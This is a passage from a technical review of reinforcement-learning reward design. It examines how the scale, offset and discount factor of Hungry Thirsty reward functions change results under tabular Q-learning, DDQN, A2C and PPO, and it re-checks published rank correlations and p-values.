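To look for such cases, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers in [a, b, c, d] one of nine values: 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 or ±1. They discarded functions that reward the agent at least as much for being hungry without thirst as for either sated state, because the best policy is then to keep drinking. They report that this left 5,196 reward functions. (Taken literally, the rule leaves 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, so the filter they ran may have been looser than the one they describe.)

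They then trained Q-learning agents with every function in four contexts. Three used the standard learning rate of 0.05 with $\gamma$ at 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and the fourth used a learning rate of 0.25 with $\gamma$ at 0.99. They ran ten trials of 2,000 episodes for each combination of function and context, or more than 100 million episodes per context.

The rankings were only weakly correlated across contexts. Kendall's $\tau_b$ was 0.12 between $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.11 between the two learning rates, 0.07 between $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, and 0.04 between $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Excluding ties, only 52% to 56% of pairs kept their order.

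Booth and colleagues report p = 0.07 for the correlation of 0.04, which can't be right if the test used all 5,196 reward functions. If two rankings of $n$ items are unrelated, the standard deviation of τ is about $2/(3\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.009 for 5,196 items. A τ of 0.04 is more than four standard deviations from zero, so the p-value should be about 0.00002. A p-value of 0.07 would fit a τ of 0.04 among about 900 reward functions, or a τ of 0.017 among 5,196. There may be a misprint, or the test may have used fewer functions. Either way, the error matters little to their argument, which depends on the correlation being small.

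A smaller set of reruns helps explain why particular reward functions fail, which correlations across thousands of functions don't do. Booth and colleagues took the functions whose scores differed most between two contexts and trained 1,000 new agents with each. The differences persisted in all nine cases, with intervals that didn't overlap. This strongly supports their first hypothesis for Q-learning, that a change of context can ruin an effective reward function.

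### Too much optimism at a high discount factor

In the reruns, the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 12,600 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 94,300 at $\gamma = 0.8$, or 6 and 47 sated steps per episode, respectively. Booth and colleagues don't explain this case. The explanation below is an inference from their published scores and the equivalence derived above.

Adding 1 to every reward turns the function into [0, 0, 0, 1.1], which is close to the task metric. It rewards the agent for being sated, except on the 10% of sated steps when thirst has just returned. At either discount factor, the best behaviour is to drink when thirsty and eat otherwise, but the two learners' tables start at different values. With the shifted rewards, every entry starts at 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and at 5 when $\gamma$ is 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that is sated a quarter of the time, as in the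 best runs, can expect a return of only about 25. At $\gamma = 0.8$, an agent at the food with no thirst can expect about 4, so a starting value of 5 is only slightly too high.

The agent must lower the inflated entries before it settles on the food. If all entries are equal and each step earns −1, one update closes a fraction $\alpha(1-\gamma)$ of the gap to the true value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that fraction is 0.0005, so closing 63% of the gap takes about 2,000 updates of every entry. An agent can reach at most 444 entries on the 6 × 6 grid, because it can be sated only on the food square. Updating 444 entries 2,000 times each takes nearly 900,000 steps, but training lasts only 400,000. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the fraction is 0.01, and closing the same share of the gap takes about 44,000 steps. These estimates are crude because agents don't visit all states equally often, but they differ by a factor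 of 20.

If this explanation is right, other reward functions with high starting values should also do badly at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the higher the starting value, the worse they should do. Eleven of the rerun functions give both hungry states the same reward ($a = b$), so they differ only in the shift and in how they reward the two sated states. Dividing the implied starting value by the average gain from a sated step, $0.9d + 0.1c - a$, gives a head start measured in sated steps. A head start of 50 means that every Q-table entry begins as if the agent could expect 50 discounted sated steps from there.

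| Reward function | Head start at γ = 0.99 | Average score over 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0, 1] | 5 | 93,200 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 9 | 98,100 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 41 | 87,400 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0] | 50 | 72,000 |
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 1] | 52 | 60,900 |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 53 | 60,100 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1] | 85 | 22,500 |
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] | 91 | 17,600 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 101 | 12,600 |
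| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 112 | 8,600 |
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | 167 | 5,200 |

Except in the top row, scores fall with every increase in the head start. The last three functions start the agent above 100, which is more than it could earn by being sated on every step forever. Booth and colleagues chose these eleven functions for reruns because they had done unusually well or badly somewhere, so the table isn't a random sample. But the scores come from new trials, and Booth and colleagues didn't choose the functions for their head starts.

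The penalty of 1 does little harm when $\gamma$ is low. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it raises the starting values by only 2, and all four of the a = b functions that Booth and colleagues reran at this discount factor averaged between 93,500 and 100,700. The lowest average came from [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5], which is last in the table. Sowerby and colleagues' advice to penalize each step should therefore specify the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on the discount factor, the learning rate, the number of table entries and the length of training.

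### A discount factor that makes thirst optimal

The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] shows the opposite pattern. It averaged 99,100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 81,600 at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 9,900 at $\gamma = 0.5$. The explanation is again inferred from the numbers, but this time it has little to do with learning speed. A hungry agent loses 0.1 per step if it isn't thirsty and only 0.05 if it is, so drinking lowers its reward per step until it reaches the food.

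At $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent that stays thirsty forever has a return of

$$\frac{-0.05}{1 - 0.5} = -0.10$$

Now suppose the agent has just drunk, and the food is five steps away, the shortest distance on the 6 × 6 grid. Ignoring the chance that thirst returns on the way, it loses 0.1 on each of five steps and then earns 0.5 a step by eating:

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) + 0.5^5 \times \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx -0.16$$

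Walking to the water yields less total reward than staying thirsty even if drinking carries no penalty, and including the penalty for drinking lowers the total to −0.18. The optimal policy is to stay thirsty wherever the food and water are placed, so a perfect learner would score as badly as Q-learning did.

A higher discount factor gives more weight to the food at the end of the walk. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the trip is worth making if the food is five steps away but not if it is sixteen, which fits the intermediate score. In Sowerby and colleagues' terms, the reward function's subjective discount, which a designer could have calculated before training, is roughly 0.7 in the easiest placement and higher in the others.

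This function also meets the definition of overfitting. It scores higher than [−1, −1, 0, 1] at $\gamma = 0.99$ (99,100 versus 60,100) but lower on average over $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ (54,500 versus 79,400).

Optimal policies can switch just as abruptly when a reward value changes and the discount factor stays fixed. In *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Farsang and Szegletes (2021) exactly solved a two-state problem in which a can-collecting robot with a low battery must choose whether to recharge or keep searching. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot has to be rescued and receives a penalty. The optimal policy is to recharge if the penalty is larger than about 0.67 and to keep searching if it is smaller.

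### Whether the best reward function changed

Booth and colleagues' second hypothesis concerns the best reward function in each context. Their sweep produced a different winner in all four:

- [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$
- [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] at $\gamma = 0.8$
- [−1, −1, 0, 1] at $\gamma = 0.5$
- [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] at $\alpha = 0.25$

To check that these differences weren't luck, Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times with each context's best reward function and compared the results with those of the top three reward functions from another context. The context's own best function did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons, and they conclude that the best reward function generally depends on the context.

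Both exceptions compare one context's winner with another's, and in both the local winner had the lower average. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the local winner averaged 98,700, and the winner from $\gamma = 0.99$ averaged 100,700. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the local winner averaged 87,700, and the winner from another context averaged 107,300. The test checked only whether the local winner was better, so the p-values of 0.99 and 1.0 are evidence that it was worse.

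The reward function [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] matched or beat the supposed best function at every discount factor. It is also the simplest of the four. It equals the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, and the multiplication makes no difference when the Q-table starts at zero. Subtracting the constant has the same effect as starting with mildly optimistic Q-values, equivalent to 9 sated steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and less than half a step at $\gamma = 0.8$. Many other functions performed badly when $\gamma$ changed, but because this one did not, the reruns don't support the claim that the best reward function changes with the discount factor.

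Which reward function did better depended on the learning rate. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the same plain function averaged 53,800, while [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] averaged 76,700. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the plain function did better, averaging 98,100 against 87,400. If both learning rates count equally, the plain function averages 75,900 and the other 82,000, so by Booth and colleagues' definition the plain function is overfit to the lower learning rate.

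The competing reward function is strange because it gives the agent 1 on the rare steps when it is sated and thirsty (c), but only 0.05 when it is sated and not thirsty (d). Yet all nine functions that Booth and colleagues highlight as the best at $\alpha = 0.25$ have this shape, with c at 0.5 or 1 and d no higher than 0.1, which is too consistent to be chance.

One possible reason is that these functions give a large head start (41 sated steps for the rival, against 9), and optimism fades five times as fast at the higher learning rate. Another is that a large $c$ gives a bonus for the state the agent lands in when thirst interrupts a meal. That state is much worse than the one before, and at $\alpha = 0.25$ a single interruption moves the estimate for eating a quarter of the way towards a low target. The bonus makes this drop smaller. The published scores can't distinguish between the two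 explanations.

### How the best of 5,196 can be lucky

The function that came first among 5,196 at $\gamma = 0.8$ then lost by almost 20,000 to one from elsewhere, as one should expect when picking the highest of many noisy averages. With only ten trials, some functions get several easy placements of food and water and few hard ones, which raises their averages.

Suppose all 5,196 functions were equally good, and their ten-trial averages varied around the true score with a standard deviation of 10,000. The highest average would then be about 37,000 above the true score. When functions do differ in quality, the top-scoring function tends to be both good and lucky, and its score usually falls on a retest. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates also causes DQN to overestimate its targets.

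The published lists contain direct evidence of luck on this scale. Booth and colleagues highlight [−1, −0.5, 1, 0] as one of the nine best reward functions at $\gamma = 0.8$, but it averaged 53,200 over 1,000 new trials in that context. The function that averaged 107,300 in the same context is not on the list.

Reward functions that are multiples of each other provide a second check. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards might stop an agent from converging at a high learning rate. This can't happen in tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and a table of zeros, because multiplying every reward by 20 multiplies every entry by 20 and leaves the order of the actions the same. [−1, −1, 0, 1] and [−0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.05] are therefore equivalent in their effect on the agent's behaviour. Yet at $\gamma = 0.5$ the first ranked first and the second ranked ninth, while two more multiples,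 [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5] and [−0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1], aren't in the top nine. The top-ranked function at $\gamma = 0.99$ also has a multiple, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 1], that is missing from the top nine.

Keeping a reward function that did well by chance is a different mistake from overfitting as Booth and colleagues define it. An overfit function is better in the context where it was tested, whereas a lucky one may be no better in any context. The designer can correct for luck by running more trials with the same learner. Testing the function with other learners would also expose the problem, but the designer might then wrongly blame the change of learner for the worse results.

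Noise of this size also lowers the rank correlations. If chance can move a function from the middle of the ranking to the top over ten trials, two rankings from the same context would disagree considerably, and a $\tau_b$ of 0.12 between different contexts would be partly due to too few trials. Running the sweep twice in one context and correlating the two rankings would measure this effect. Booth and colleagues don't report this correlation, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ and how much from chance. Using the same ten placements for every reward function would have removed some of the noise without additional training.

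## How deep algorithms turn rewards into updates

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which actions a tabular Q-learning agent prefers if its table starts at zero, because all its estimates grow by the same factor. It can greatly change what a deep algorithm learns, because the size of a reward also affects how far the network's weights move.

### From reward to gradient in DDQN

Suppose a DDQN agent eats and receives a reward of 1. When the algorithm later draws that step from its replay memory, the reward is part of the target $Y$. With a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, every weight moves in proportion to the error, $\delta = Y - Q(s, a)$.

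The last layer of the network is usually linear:

$$Q(s, a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

Here $h(s)$ is the output of the hidden layers, which all actions share, and $w_a$ and $b_a$ are the final weights and the bias for action $a$. If rewards are 10 times larger, the errors are too, and so are the updates to $w_a$. This is reasonable, since $w_a$ has to end up 10 times larger. But updates to the hidden layers are proportional to $\delta$ times $w_a$, and once $w_a$ has grown, both are 10 times larger, so the updates are 100 times larger. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that there is no good reason for this, and that very large updates can push a deep network into a region where its errors are high. To cancel the change exactly, a designer would have to multiply the initial final-layer weights and biases by 10 and divide the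 hidden layers' learning rate by 100.

Many implementations use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This removes most of the tenfold and hundredfold increases. But the final layer then has to reach values 10 times as large in steps of about the same size, so learning can slow down instead of becoming unstable.

The target network adds a delay that matters mainly for constant reward offsets. If every step earns −1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value of every state is −100. Even if the network fitted its targets perfectly, its estimate after $n$ rounds of fitting and copying, starting from zero, would be $-100(1 - 0.99^n)$. It would take 100 rounds to get 63% of the way to −100.

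### Clipped errors and clipped rewards

The original DQN clipped its rewards and errors to between −1 and 1 so that one set of hyperparameters could work for many Atari games. With clipped errors, an error of 50 moves the weights no further than an error of 1. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, has the same effect.

Clipping errors makes training more stable, but it can also change which action the agent prefers. For example, suppose that in a one-step task, action A always gives a reward of 0.05, while action B gives 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0, an average of 0.1. No error exceeds 1, so the network learns both averages correctly and the agent picks B. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the network still learns the correct value for A, 0.5, but it underestimates B. One time in ten, B gives 10, and clipping limits the upward error to 1. The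 other nine times, B gives 0, and the downward error is the current estimate, $q$. The estimate settles where these updates balance, at $0.9q = 0.1$, so $q$ is about 0.11 instead of 1. The agent now picks A, although B's average reward is still twice as large.

Clipping the rewards themselves changes the task more directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN receives a reward of 1 for it, the same as for a pellet. The agent therefore maximises how often it scores rather than its total points.

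The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found for Hungry Thirsty is [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. Multiplying it by 10 and clipping gives [−0.5, −0.1, 1, 1], which is still sensible. But also subtracting 10 before clipping gives [−1, −1, 0, −1]. The agent then gets −1 on every step except when it is sated and thirst has just returned, which happens on one sated step in ten. It still has to eat to reach that state, but it gets useful feedback much less often, and the reward gives it no incentive to drink.

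### Why optimism fades unpredictably in a network

Subtracting a constant from every reward makes a Q-table optimistic, and it does the same to a network with a linear last layer. If every reward falls by 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and every output bias starts 100 lower, the errors, gradients and agent's behaviour stay the same, provided that every target includes an estimate of future reward, as is also required for a table. If the designer leaves the biases alone, the agent behaves as if it had the original rewards and its estimates had started 100 higher.

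The difference is in how the optimism wears off. In a table, an untried action keeps its high starting value until the agent tries it. In a network, an update for action $a$ in state $s$ also changes the estimate for $a$ in every other state $s'$. Counting only the last layer, that change is

$$\alpha \delta \left( h(s) \cdot h(s') + 1 \right)$$

Many networks use hidden units whose output is never negative. In these networks, an output-layer update that lowers the estimate for an action in one state lowers it in every state. The agent can therefore come to avoid an action in states where it has never tried it. Updates to the hidden layers also raise or lower the estimates for other actions.

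Replay speeds this up because if DDQN trains on a batch of 128 after every step, it uses each stored step about 128 times before discarding it, while tabular Q-learning uses each step once. With DDQN, how long the optimism lasts depends on the random initial weights, the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data, so a designer can't work it out beforehand, although they can with a table.

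### A2C and the entropy bonus

In A2C, the reward enters both the actor's update and the critic's. The algorithm minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = -A \log \pi(a|s) + c_v \left( R - V(s) \right)^2 - \beta H(\pi)$$

$R$ is the discounted reward from a stretch of play plus the critic's estimate for the final state, $A$ is the advantage $R - V(s)$, and $H$ is the policy's entropy. The constants $c_v$ and $\beta$ weight the value loss and the entropy bonus. The algorithm treats $A$ as a fixed number when it updates the actor.

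With rewards 10 times larger, the first term grows 10-fold and the second 100-fold, but the entropy bonus stays the same size. Its influence on the policy therefore falls to a tenth, as if the designer had divided $\beta$ by 10. In a one-step task, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus the entropy bonus picks one action over another with odds of $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the difference between their rewards. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value Booth and colleagues used, a difference of 0.01 makes the better action 2.7 times as likely as the other. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the better action 22,000 times as likely as the other.

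With six actions, the entropy bonus is at most $0.01 \times \ln 6$, or about 0.018, in any state. This is almost twice the hunger penalty of 0.01 in Singh and colleagues' best reward function, but far smaller than the reward of 1 for eating. An A2C agent may keep acting almost at random if its rewards are very small, or settle on the first rewarded behavior it finds if they are very large.

This sensitivity to scale can also occur without a neural network. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a tabular version of A2C, and its performance fell rapidly when the reward scale was well below or well above 1. Q-learning avoids the problem because its greedy choice depends only on the order of its estimates, whereas A2C's policy depends on the size of every update it has received. In such a small problem, tuning the learning rate separately for each scale would also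 have worked.

Changing only the scale of rewards can leave A2C playing about as badly as random play. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) trained A2C on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. The average scores over 12 runs were 0.008, 0.993 and 0.002, respectively, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. The effect of smaller changes depended on the game. In a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, A2C kept at least 90% of its score when rewards were 10 or 100 times larger. In a miniature Freeway, multiplying rewards by 10 did no harm, but dividing them by 10 cut the score by more than 99%.

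Subtracting a constant from the rewards affects A2C differently from Q-learning. Once the critic has learned the offset, $R$ and $V(s)$ are lower by the same amount and the advantage is unchanged. Until then, the advantages are too low, and most updates make the action the agent has just taken less likely. But these changes cancel when averaged over the actions the policy might take, because lowering the probability of one action raises that of the others. The offset therefore adds noise to the actor's updates but, unlike an optimistic Q-table, doesn't systematically push the agent towards untried actions.

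### PPO and normalised advantages

Without any additions, PPO responds to the size of rewards much as A2C does, except that its clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far on one batch. However, most implementations also normalise the advantages in each batch:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch's advantages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the advantages by 10 also multiplies $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ by 10, so the policy term and its balance with the entropy bonus stay the same.

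Normalisation also removes information about how far apart samples were. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of two samples, whose normalised advantages are always +1 and −1, whether they were originally 0.001 or 1,000 apart. Larger batches have a milder version of this problem. A 2026 textbook, also called *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that statistics from small minibatches can be noisy. If a Hungry Thirsty agent never eats during a batch and every reward is zero, the advantages contain only the critic's errors, and normalisation scales those errors up to the usual size.

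Constant offsets are harder to remove. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) offers a proof that normalising returns makes policy-gradient learning unaffected by scaling and shifting, but the proof treats a shift as the same constant added to every return. In an episode that ends after 200 steps, subtracting 10 from each reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ lowers the return from the first step by 866 and the return from the last step by 10. Subtracting the batch mean can't remove that difference. As *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains, an offset forces the network to estimate how long the episode has left. The network can't do this in Hungry Thirsty because the state doesn't include the time.

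*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) gives stricter conditions for its own algorithm, which also normalises advantages. The task must never end, and the value networks must be able to represent the shifted values. The optimal values then scale and shift with the rewards, and the actor's gradient at those values stays the same. The result doesn't guarantee that a network that starts near zero will reach the optimal values equally fast for every scale and shift.

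PPO's critic still learns from unnormalised returns unless the implementation scales them separately. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network. They subtracted various constants from a reward of 1 for each step with no compromised machines, and at first found that the constant had a significant effect. They attribute this to the standard implementation's limit on the combined size of the policy and value gradients. A large offset makes the value gradient so large that when the algorithm scales both gradients down to fit the limit, the policy gradient becomes small. The value gradient was 4.3 times as large as the policy gradient with no offset, and 14.4 times as large with an offset of 1.5.

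Bates and colleagues then gave the policy and the critic separate networks and separate limits, and tuned some hyperparameters further. After these changes, scores with two possible actions were nearly the same at all five offsets. With a third action and a random order of attack and defence, the largest offset still did worse, averaging 4.98 compromised machines compared with 2.0 to 2.7 at the other offsets.

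They give no figures for the harm before the fix, and their earlier experiment with an offset of 1 found little harm. In six comparisons with the original reward, the offset reward tied in four, did better in one and did worse in one. Adam may partly explain this, since it cancels any shrinkage of the gradients that is constant across updates.

### One reward function under each algorithm

Suppose a designer starts with the task metric for Hungry Thirsty, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplies it by 10 to get [0, 0, 10, 10], and then subtracts 10 to get [−10, −10, 0, 0]. All three reward functions have the same best policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the subtraction lowers every long-run value by 1,000. The table below shows the effect on each learner, assuming the updates don't treat step 200 as the end of the task. "Bare" means the algorithm with plain gradient descent and no clipping or normalisation of rewards,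 errors, gradients or advantages.

| Learner | After multiplying by 10 | After then subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | Behaviour doesn't change if the table starts at zero | Same as starting every entry 1,000 higher, so the agent explores far more |
| Bare DDQN | Final-layer updates are 10 times larger, hidden-layer updates up to 100 times | Same as starting every output 1,000 higher, but the optimism fades in many states at once |
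| DDQN with clipped errors | Errors above 1 no longer increase the update, and estimates of uncertain rewards can be wrong | Estimates can fall to their new level only at a limited speed |
| DDQN with clipped rewards | The agent receives [0, 0, 1, 1] again, so nothing changes | The agent receives [−1, −1, 0, 0], as if the designer had subtracted 1 from the metric |
| Bare A2C | The policy gradient is 10 times larger and the entropy bonus has a tenth of its former influence | The average policy gradient doesn't change, but it is noisier until the critic learns the offset |
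| A2C with a limit on gradient size | The limit keeps updates small, but the entropy bonus still loses influence | Value errors can take up most of the limit and shrink the policy update |
| Bare PPO | As for bare A2C, with less incentive for large changes of policy | As for bare A2C |
| PPO with normalised advantages | The policy term and its balance with the entropy bonus don't change, but the value gradient is at least 10 times larger | Most of the constant drops out of the policy term, but the critic still has to learn it |

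Adding Adam to any of the deep algorithms would make the larger gradients matter less. But it can't restore the entropy bonus's influence in A2C, because Adam adjusts the gradient after the algorithm has added the terms.

### Attempts to remove the scale

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to stop clipping rewards without having to find a new learning rate for every game. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the network to predict $(Y - \mu)/\sigma$. This creates a problem of its own, because each change to $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would alter all the agent's value estimates. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment:

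$$w_{new} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{new}} w, \qquad b_{new} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{new}}{\sigma_{new}}$$

Pop-Art leaves the network's value estimates unchanged when it rescales the learning targets. On 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size for DDQN varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art (leaving out the most extreme 5% of games). Scores with Pop-Art were at least as good as with clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median improvement was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34%, because scores rose enormously in a few games and fell sharply in others.

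Learning from true rewards instead of clipped ones raised scores in some games and lowered them in others. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with true rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly for a large number of points, but the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents short-sighted. This matters for reward design because a short-sighted agent can score more with a less accurate reward function.

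*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended Pop-Art to an actor-critic algorithm but still tuned the entropy coefficient. In Luo's 2026 experiments on Catch, adding Pop-Art to A2C raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were 1,000 times larger, but the score stayed near zero when they were 1,000 times smaller. An entropy bonus that outweighed the tiny rewards or a lower limit on Pop-Art's scale estimate could explain this, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

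Luo mainly studied Disco103, an update rule that was found by automated search and keeps a memory of earlier updates. On Catch, it scored at least 0.8 at every reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000. Without the memory, it did so only at scales from 1 to 1,000. On Freeway, Disco103 too failed when rewards were 10 times smaller.

Another way to avoid clipping is to compress large values. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a function close to $\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1$, with the sign of $z$ restored. In Ms. Pac-Man, this turns the 10 points for a dot into about 2.3 and the 100 points for a cherry into about 9, so the agent can still tell them apart.

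Multiplying rewards by a constant has had mixed results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that it could have a large but inconsistent effect on deep algorithms, varying with the task and the scaling factor. The effect also depended on whether the network used layer normalisation. Engstrom and colleagues later drew attention to how much PPO depends on dividing rewards by the standard deviation of the returns. A follow-up, *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), reported that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and suggested that it works by matching the rewards to the critic's initial estimates. But in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), shrinking the rewards in a network-defence task only made PPO take longer to reach about the same score.

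Reward centering deals with offsets instead of scale. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract a running estimate $\bar{R}$ of the average reward, so that Q-learning's error becomes

$$\delta = r - \bar{R} + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b) - Q(s, a)$$

The algorithm also moves $\bar{R}$ a little in the direction of $\delta$ at each step. One experiment added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in a task of accepting or rejecting jobs in a queue. Tabular Q-learning behaved very differently in the five versions, but with centering its learning curves were nearly the same. At $\gamma = 0.99$, centering reduced the typical size of the learned values from 268 to 0.4. DQN showed the same pattern in a version of Catch without episodes. In a preliminary test with 10 runs per task, centering slightly improved PPO on six simulated robots.

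Naik and colleagues developed reward centering for tasks that never end. If reaching a goal ends the episode and each step before it gives a reward of −1, centering could turn all the rewards into zeros, and reaching the goal sooner would no longer increase the agent's return. Centering would also cancel a penalty that a designer had added to make Q-learning explore, since it removes offsets whether they are deliberate or accidental.

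The typical size of rewards also changes as the agent improves, so a running mean and standard deviation can be out of date. *K-Score* (2026) proposes replacing them with a Kalman filter, which treats each return or advantage as a noisy measurement of an underlying signal that drifts.

### Whether normalisation makes PPO easier to tune

If normalisation removed the effects of reward scale, a single set of hyperparameters might work for more tasks. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) tested this with PPO and six variants, each adding one kind of normalisation. They tried 625 combinations of four hyperparameters (the actor's and critic's learning rates, the entropy coefficient, and a setting for how far ahead the advantage estimates extend) on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each.

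One measure of an algorithm's sensitivity is its average score when tuned separately for each task, minus its average score with the best single setting for all tasks. A sensitive algorithm scores much lower when its user can't retune it for each task.

No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both. The score rose more than sensitivity with the standard method, which normalises each minibatch, but the reverse was true for the other two, which divide advantages by the range of recent returns. Compressing the critic's targets with a logarithm lowered the score. Normalising the agent's observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the result was too uncertain to tell.

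These results are consistent with the algebra above, because Adkins and colleagues compared different tasks instead of rescaling the rewards of one task. The tasks also differ in ways that normalising rewards can't fix, such as how the robots move. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that the five robots may have been too similar in reward size for the logarithm to help. Sullivan and colleagues had earlier found the logarithm especially useful in Atari games without reward clipping, although they didn't tune each variant. In PPO, normalising advantages removes one reason to retune the entropy coefficient when the reward scale changes, but the best settings can still differ from task to task.

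## The same rewards under Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO

If the size and offset of rewards affect each algorithm differently, a set of reward functions should rank differently under different algorithms. Booth and colleagues tested this on the 6 × 6 Hungry Thirsty grid with 107 reward functions that participants in their user study wrote. All 107 are valid when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but not necessarily in harder placements. They trained ten agents per algorithm with each function for 5,000 episodes, using the standard settings.

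The deep half of the experiment used so few reward functions because deep agents train slowly. On the researchers' machine, training one agent took an average of 186 seconds with DDQN, 415 with PPO and 511 with A2C. Run one after another, the deep experiments take about two weeks, and training deep agents on all 5,196 functions from the tabular sweep would have taken nearly two years.

### The six rank correlations

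The first two columns of figures below follow from the published correlations. The last column is a rough 95% interval, calculated from the number of functions.

| Pair of algorithms | $\tau_b$ | Pairs of functions in the same order (ignoring ties) | Approximate interval for $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 56.5% | 0.00 to 0.26 |
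| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 49.5% | −0.14 to 0.12 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% | −0.17 to 0.09 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% | −0.19 to 0.07 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% | −0.21 to 0.05 |

Under Booth and colleagues' thresholds, the last four pairs are uncorrelated, and PPO and Q-learning are weakly correlated. Only PPO and A2C contradict their third hypothesis, that rankings in different contexts are unrelated. These two algorithms have the most in common, since both learn an explicit policy from fresh data using a critic and an entropy bonus.

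The correlations don't separate tabular Q-learning from the deep algorithms. DDQN's update rule is the closest to Q-learning's, but Q-learning's ranking is more similar to PPO's than to DDQN's. Sampling error could account for much of that difference.

With 107 functions and no real relationship, the standard error of τ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 219}{9 \times 107 \times 106}} \approx 0.07$$

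None of the intervals in the table fits inside the band from −0.1 to 0.1 that counts as uncorrelated. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, an interval that narrow would require about 170 functions. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent functions, and participants often edited one function to make the next. For example, the set includes both [0, 0, 5, 10] and [0, 0, 5.5, 10].

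The experiment therefore shows only loosely that the measured rankings are uncorrelated, but it rules out close agreement between them. Among the four pairs of algorithms with correlations near zero, the highest interval ends at 0.12, a correlation at which 56% of pairs of reward functions would keep their order.

The p-values Booth and colleagues report are higher than this standard error implies. A τ of 0.25 among 107 functions should give a p-value of about 0.0001, but they report 0.01. A τ of 0.13 should give about 0.05, but they report 0.08. Tied scores or a few missing functions might explain some of the difference.

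### Which functions came out on top

The task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best reward function with both PPO and A2C. DDQN did best with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] and Q-learning with a third function, so the best function differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms. Booth and colleagues didn't retrain agents to check these three functions against each other, as they did when they varied Q-learning's hyperparameters, so some may have come out best by chance.

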